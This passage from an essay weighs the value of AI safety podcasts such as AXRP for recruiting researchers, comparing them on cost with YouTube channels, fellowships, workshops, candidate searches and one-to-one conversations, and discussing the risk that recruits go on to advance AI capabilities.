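Another reply is that long interviews make deference less necessary, because guests have time to give reasons that a listener can check. The best AXRP episodes support this. In August 2026, Filan interviewed Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, and spent almost an hour on its underlying forecasts. They separately discussed how fast AI systems' time horizons would grow, how much computing power would become available, and how long it would take to go from superhuman programmers to superintelligence. A listener who finds one of these steps unconvincing can work out how much of the conclusion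 depends on it. The episode notes also link to a long critique of the scenario's forecasting models, and to a reply.

Sometimes the checking turns up a mistake. Filan published a note under the February 2026 episode, on programs that read each other's code, in which his guest, Caspar Oesterheld, said that an answer he had given two hours into the conversation was wrong. The answer was about what happens when two programs simulate each other using shared random numbers. Few listeners would have noticed the error, and someone who never opened the notes would still believe the original answer. But the note shows that guests can correct themselves in public, and that even an expert speaking carefully about his own research can make mistakes.

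On The 80,000 Hours Podcast, guests can have their mistakes cut before release, so listeners get a more accurate episode but lose some evidence about how reliable the guest is. An essay on a public forum is easier to challenge than an interview, edited or not, because readers can quote a sentence and reply directly underneath. In the comments on Hutchinson's update, for example, people who wanted more sceptics on the podcast made their case and the team answered them.

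Hosts can also test a guest's reasons. In *my top 10 picks from 200 episodes of the 80k podcast*, a long-time listener praises Wiblin's debate with Elie Hassenfeld, who runs the charity evaluator GiveWell, about whether charities should help poor people directly or try to speed up economic growth. The listener says it did not feel like a softball interview, and wished Wiblin had defended his own position more, because he clearly had some sympathy with the other side. An AI safety interview in which the host openly disagreed with the guest's research plan would give listeners much more to judge than a friendly explanation of it.

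Until more episodes work like this, listeners can compare speakers who disagree. In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast as they can. Someone who has just heard them could listen to Shah's June interview next and write down the first claim on which the two men differ. Both have led safety work at a major AI company, so the listener would still have to look elsewhere for someone who thinks the whole field is a mistake.

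## Are podcasts good value compared with other ways of recruiting researchers?

A podcast can be good value even if it brings very few extra people into technical AI safety, because a dozen episodes of a show like AXRP can cost less than one fellowship place. But there is no good estimate of how many people any podcast brings in, so the cost per extra researcher is unknown. The most detailed public comparison covers YouTube channels, including some interview shows, and measures how long people watch. Workshops and one-to-one conversations cost far more per person reached, but organisers can choose participants who already have the right skills.

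### A price for viewers' attention

Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, set out to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health charities. They began with videos because viewing figures are easy to collect. For each channel, they estimated how many minutes people had spent watching, adjusted the total for quality, and divided it by the cost:

quality-adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

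The share watched is how much of a video the average viewer sees. Some creators supplied their own viewing data. For the rest, Abramovitch and Austin generally assumed 33%.

Qa is the quality of the audience. A person chosen at random from the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence or at a turning point in their career counts for more. Qf, or fidelity, covers how well a video gets its message across and how important that message is. The average Robert Miles video scores 1, so a channel scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of his videos. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear. Someone who most wants viewers to take up AI safety careers might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development and −1 to one calling for the fastest possible development.

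The cost includes the creator's unpaid work, valued at what they could earn, minus any income from adverts and sponsors. By this measure, good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. YouTube adverts would buy about eight minutes of viewing per dollar, and paying people the average global wage to watch would buy ten. The gap is partly due to the quality weights, which weren't applied to these two alternatives. Austin Chen thought the average global wage might be too low a baseline, since YouTube viewers are richer than average.

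### An interview show as an example

Abramovitch estimated that The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz's interview show, cost $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, for a net cost of $250,000. The show's audience weight was 6 and its fidelity weight was 0.5.

Suppose its message weight was 0.8, it released 200 episodes of 90 minutes in that time, each episode got 10,000 views, and viewers watched 12% of an episode on average. That makes 21.6 million minutes of viewing (200 × 10,000 × 90 × 0.12), or about 52 million after applying the three weights. Dividing the weighted total by $250,000 gives 207 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

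The 12% comes from Michaël Trazzi, host of the AI safety interview show The Inside View, who gave it as the average for his most viewed podcasts. Using 33% instead would give a result of 570. Income matters just as much. The Cognitive Revolution would score only 69 if the formula didn't subtract income, while a show that broke even would have no net cost and so an infinite score. Abramovitch acknowledged that The Cognitive Revolution's revenue partly breaks the formula. A donor may reasonably care only about the net cost, but whoever pays for the hours Labenz spends on the show, he can't spend them on something else.

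Now compare the show with an imaginary explainer channel that scores 240. In this table, only the interview show's audience weight changes.

| Audience weight of the interview show | Interview show | Explainer channel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 240 |
| 6 | 207 | 240 |
| 8 | 276 | 240 |
| 12 | 415 | 240 |

The ranking switches at an audience weight of about 7. That happens to be roughly what the average American would score if the weight depended only on income, since US income per person is about seven times the world average. A small disagreement about who listens can therefore change which project looks better, and the weights are mostly judgement calls. Abramovitch and Austin gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and the audience of Rational Animations, an animated channel, a weight of 4. Trazzi thought this gap was too wide, since people may name Miles first simply because he was the earliest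 AI safety YouTuber.

Errors in the data can matter even more. Abramovitch credited Miles with about 32 million minutes of viewing for $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar before weighting. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and that his videos had about 144 million minutes of viewing, including those on Computerphile, a computer science channel. Those figures give about 480 minutes per dollar. Some of the difference arises because the $1 million was meant to include Miles's unpaid time. Still, a funder who used the first figure could have underestimated his value fifteenfold.

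### Why the ranking left out the Dwarkesh Podcast

Chen wanted to include the Dwarkesh Podcast because it reaches important people, but Abramovitch thought very few of its videos counted as AI safety. They left it out after Abramovitch informally surveyed about 50 people, asking questions such as who their favourite AI safety creator was. Everyone named Miles first, and nobody named Dwarkesh Patel. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

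This poll is weak evidence about recruitment. Abramovitch met most of the 50 people at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event, and chose only about four for their work in the field. The wording also counted against general interviewers, because someone who decided to enter AI safety after hearing Patel interview Paul Christiano might not think of Patel as an "AI safety creator".

One commenter suggested including Patel's show and using the weights to account for its other subjects. If 5% of his viewing time concerned AI safety and his audience had a weight of 60, his channel would score the same per minute as one wholly about AI safety with an audience weight of 3. The formula allows weights up to 100 in normal cases, so 60 is not absurd by its standards. According to Abramovitch, Jane Street, a trading firm that competes for mathematically talented graduates, pays to advertise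 on the show. This is better evidence for recruitment than the heads of state Chen pointed to among Patel's fans, who are unlikely to retrain as interpretability researchers.

### Does watch time lead to a career?

Trazzi argued in a published reply that funders who want people to act should count how many viewers do so. His example was a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that asked viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. Trazzi thought it worked because the entire video was about sending the email. A campaign video on the much larger Rational Animations channel produced fewer emails.

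An email takes seconds, though, and Trazzi accepted that other videos might be the first step in a career change that takes years. If funders ranked podcasts by immediate responses, they would favour shows that asked for something easy. Applications to fellowships and introductory courses would measure recruitment better, since they take more effort and bring people closer to a job.

Another commenter said that counting minutes of viewing is like counting the malaria nets a charity hands out rather than the cases of malaria they prevent. Nets have a known effect on malaria, but nobody has established what effect an hour of AXRP has.

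Michael Dickens, who recalculated the ranking in several ways, thought the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. When he ranked channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's short TikTok clips came first with 217, compared with 23 for The Cognitive Revolution and seven for Miles. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video and often follow effective altruism for one to three years before making a significant career change.

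Abramovitch's reply is partly persuasive for technical research. Someone can learn from a 30-second clip that AI might be dangerous, but the clip is too short to explain a research problem well enough for them to judge whether they would like working on it. But another 50 hours of listening probably does little more to recruit someone who has already listened for 50 and applied to MATS. The most valuable hours probably fall between those two stages, and total watch time doesn't show how many listeners are there.

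Surveys could at least show whether people change their minds. Otto, founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, reported that on average 22% of people came to see AI as an existential risk after reading or watching the organization's media work, and still thought so later. A podcast could survey new listeners in the same way, then ask them months later whether they had taken a course or applied for anything.

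### What podcasts and advertising cost

The Long-Term Future Fund's report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a grant of $23,544 for 12 more episodes of AXRP, which gives a rough cost of $1,962 per episode. The grant covered Filan's time as well as hosting, editing and transcription.

Asya Bergal, who then chaired the fund, had listened to or read several episodes and thought Filan asked good questions. Bergal recommended the grant because informal conversations can reveal why researchers do their work and how confident they are in it. Bergal did not look closely at the survey data Filan had sent on how people rated the show against other resources. The fund was mainly paying for a better understanding of research, so any recruits would have been an extra benefit.

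In AXRP's *Supporting the podcast*, Filan calls his listener base small and asks for donations. If 1,000 people each heard an hour of an episode, the cost would be about $2 per hour of listening. Donations help pay for the show and give funders some evidence that listeners value it, though students about to change careers may be the least able to donate.

The stipend and computing budget for one MATS fellow in summer 2026 came to $27,000, excluding the cost of staff and mentors. If the fellowship raised a person's chance of entering the field from 50% to 80%, each additional researcher would cost at least $90,000 ($27,000 ÷ 0.3). AXRP would match that figure if it added one researcher for every 46 episodes, or about one every four years at its usual rate.

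That seems achievable, but the comparison is too favourable to the podcast. The AXRP grant dates from 2022 or 2023, and costs have probably risen. More importantly, many people whom a podcast inspires will still need a fellowship, which adds to the cost of recruiting them. Some may also need a grant while they change careers. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists three such grants, of $30,000, $61,000 and $70,000, each for six months of moving into AI safety work. Any one of these would have paid for more than a year of AXRP at the earlier rate.

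Advertising that attracts a large audience may still be an expensive way to reach the most promising people. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsorship of YouTube creators over two and a half years. The results generally met or exceeded its expectations, and its newsletter grew from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. But an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the adverts were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough, so it decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

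The cost of The 80,000 Hours Podcast is less clear, because the $10.4 million that 80,000 Hours spent in 2024 covers all its programmes. If the podcast had used a fifth of that, each of its roughly 375,000 listening hours would have cost about $5.50.

Its sister programme, AI in Context, is much cheaper per hour. Its first long video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or around 11 cents for each of the 1.4 million hours people spent watching it. The second cost 39 cents per hour. But the video team at 80,000 Hours thinks an hour of video could be worth anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it wants to reach and may watch passively, though more of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise.

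If an hour of video is worth 1/3 of an hour on the website, the first video cost 33 cents per equivalent website hour. If it is worth 1/300, the video cost $33. If a podcast hour is worth as much as a website hour and costs $5.50, the video could be about 17 times cheaper than the podcast or six times more expensive. Better accounting would not narrow this range much, so 80,000 Hours would have to find out what viewers and listeners did afterwards.

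### Hits and failures

Asya of Coefficient Giving thinks content has to be very good to matter, but programmes don't have to be. If so, starting a podcast is a risky way to recruit, because an average interview competes with thousands of better ones and most people will never hear it. A student group with an average reading list can still help its members make friends who share their interest.

If this is right, the average result of successful podcasts is a poor guide to whether someone should start another. Suppose ten people each spend $25,000 on a new show. Nine find almost no listeners, and the tenth leads five people into the field. The successful show cost $5,000 per recruit, but all ten together cost $50,000 per recruit. Abramovitch and Austin's ranking covers established channels, and a commenter noted that anyone judging the whole approach should also count the channels that collapsed.

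It is also hard to predict which attempts will succeed. The AI in Context team expected its first long video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but it had 8.9 million by late 2025. A funder could reasonably back several cheap pilot shows, then give more money to any that produced fellowship applicants or course enrolments. This would be easier to justify than funding one expensive show for years without checking its effects.

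### Workshops, searches and conversations

Events can select people much more carefully. According to Bergal and colleagues, the Long-Term Future Fund gave the AI company Conjecture $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan. Conjecture planned to invite about 40 people, half of them AI researchers and half alignment researchers from the US and UK. The workshop was meant to encourage the AI researchers to work on safety, so it cost about $3,600 per potential recruit, nearly as much as two AXRP episodes. Many of the Japanese guests were scientists who led laboratories or held senior technical jobs, and a podcast in English would probably have reached few of them.

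Bergal also recommended a retreat for the winners of a contest on an alignment problem. The winners had already shown unusual ability in the subject, and Bergal thought retreats where newcomers meet professionals had a strong record of getting the newcomers more involved. The contest had largely selected the attendees before anyone paid for travel. A podcast can't select people this way because the host rarely knows who is listening.

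Searching for candidates on behalf of employers leads even more directly to a job. From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 of these searches, about 20 for each placement it knew they had helped bring about. Each search usually took two to five hours before 80,000 Hours automated most of the work. At that rate, a placement would take about 40 to 100 hours of staff time. Automated searches take only about five minutes of a person's time, but 80,000 Hours was still unsure how well they compared with manual ones.

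The 80,000 Hours search service draws on people the organisation already knows, some of whom may have found 80,000 Hours through the podcast. In those cases, the podcast and the search service would each deserve part of the credit for a hire. If 80,000 Hours compared their costs as though they were alternatives, it could end up cutting the podcast and having fewer candidates for its searches a few years later.

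Conversations can also influence people who are already qualified. Vael Gates, one of the eleven people interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher*, talked to 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI. Of those Gates followed up with, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it led them to do something new at work.

These are self-reports, and some people may have wanted to please an interviewer they had enjoyed talking to. "Something new at work" could mean starting a safety project or just reading a paper. But even a small change could be valuable, because these people already knew how to do AI research, whereas a podcast listener may need years of training.

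Suppose each conversation took four hours, including finding the person and preparing, at $50 an hour. At a rate of 15%, each person who did something new would cost about $1,300. An AXRP episode would match this if it led one or two listeners to do something new at work, which is quite plausible. But the conversations probably reached more people who would never have chosen to listen to AXRP, and Gates could respond to each person's objections, while Filan can only guess what his listeners' objections are.

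### What is one more entrant worth?

Employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 had a greater shortage of senior people than of junior ones, which weakens the case for podcasts that mainly attract students. A student who hears an episode in 2026, studies for two years and then completes a fellowship may not be able to lead a team until well into the 2030s. Meanwhile, she needs supervision from the senior researchers who are in short supply.

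Competition limits the value Ines adds in a job, just as it does in a fellowship. If she does 10% better work than the next candidate would have done, the field gains that 10%, plus whatever the other candidate does instead. This is a particular problem for podcasts because they can interest thousands of people in the field without creating any jobs or supervisors.

Podcasts aimed at experienced people may be worth more. A machine learning engineer with ten years' experience might need only a clear account of an open problem and an introduction to the right team, and she could start soon. 80,000 Hours restarted its search service in 2023 partly because transformative AI seemed more likely to arrive soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. The same reasoning favours an AXRP episode that prompts an engineer to apply this month over an introductory episode that may recruit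 a first-year student in 2030.

More money could change which people the field needs. EA Funds announced in 2026 that it was closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund for technical safety, governance and related work. It expects a lot of new philanthropic money and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it well, so the new fund plans to back early-stage projects quickly and accept that some will fail. Those projects first need founders and research leads, and will hire juniors too if they grow. An interview that persuades one capable founder to start a project could therefore lead to jobs for ten listeners of other episodes.

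### Recruits who end up advancing AI capabilities

Some people object that recruiting for AI safety can make AI more dangerous. A newcomer may learn machine learning to work on safety, take a job at a leading AI company, and end up making its models more powerful. A few MATS alumni work on capabilities. Podcasts may add to this problem by making AI companies sound exciting to listeners who never take a safety job, and those listeners wouldn't appear in surveys of the safety field.

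Safety research can also have this effect directly. Zhang and colleagues describe a $40,000 grant to help researchers publish a method of steering language models by altering their internal activity. Better steering could make models safer, but it could also make them more profitable and so speed up the development of stronger ones. Linch Zhang thought the grant was probably right, but said the fund's managers often found such decisions difficult. When asked, the managers couldn't give strong assurances that the fund would not support harmful work.

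People who favour recruitment can reply that many of these engineers would have worked on AI anyway. If a podcast persuades one of them to spend five years on safety before moving to capabilities, the safety field may still gain. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so an extra person probably makes less difference to capabilities. And if everyone worried about AI refused to learn technical skills, AI companies would have to fill their safety jobs with people who were less worried.

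If a podcast recruits nine people who do useful safety work and one who advances capabilities, it does harm overall only if that one person does more damage than the other nine do good. Someone who thinks most safety methods mainly help companies sell stronger models would doubt that all nine were doing good. Better data on where recruits work would not settle that disagreement, because the two sides could judge the same job at Anthropic differently.

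Hosts can still reduce the risk by asking guests who are recruiting what a new employee would work on, whether the employee could refuse to move to a capabilities team, and what would make the guest resign. Listeners could compare the answers before applying, and would also learn something if a guest avoided the questions.
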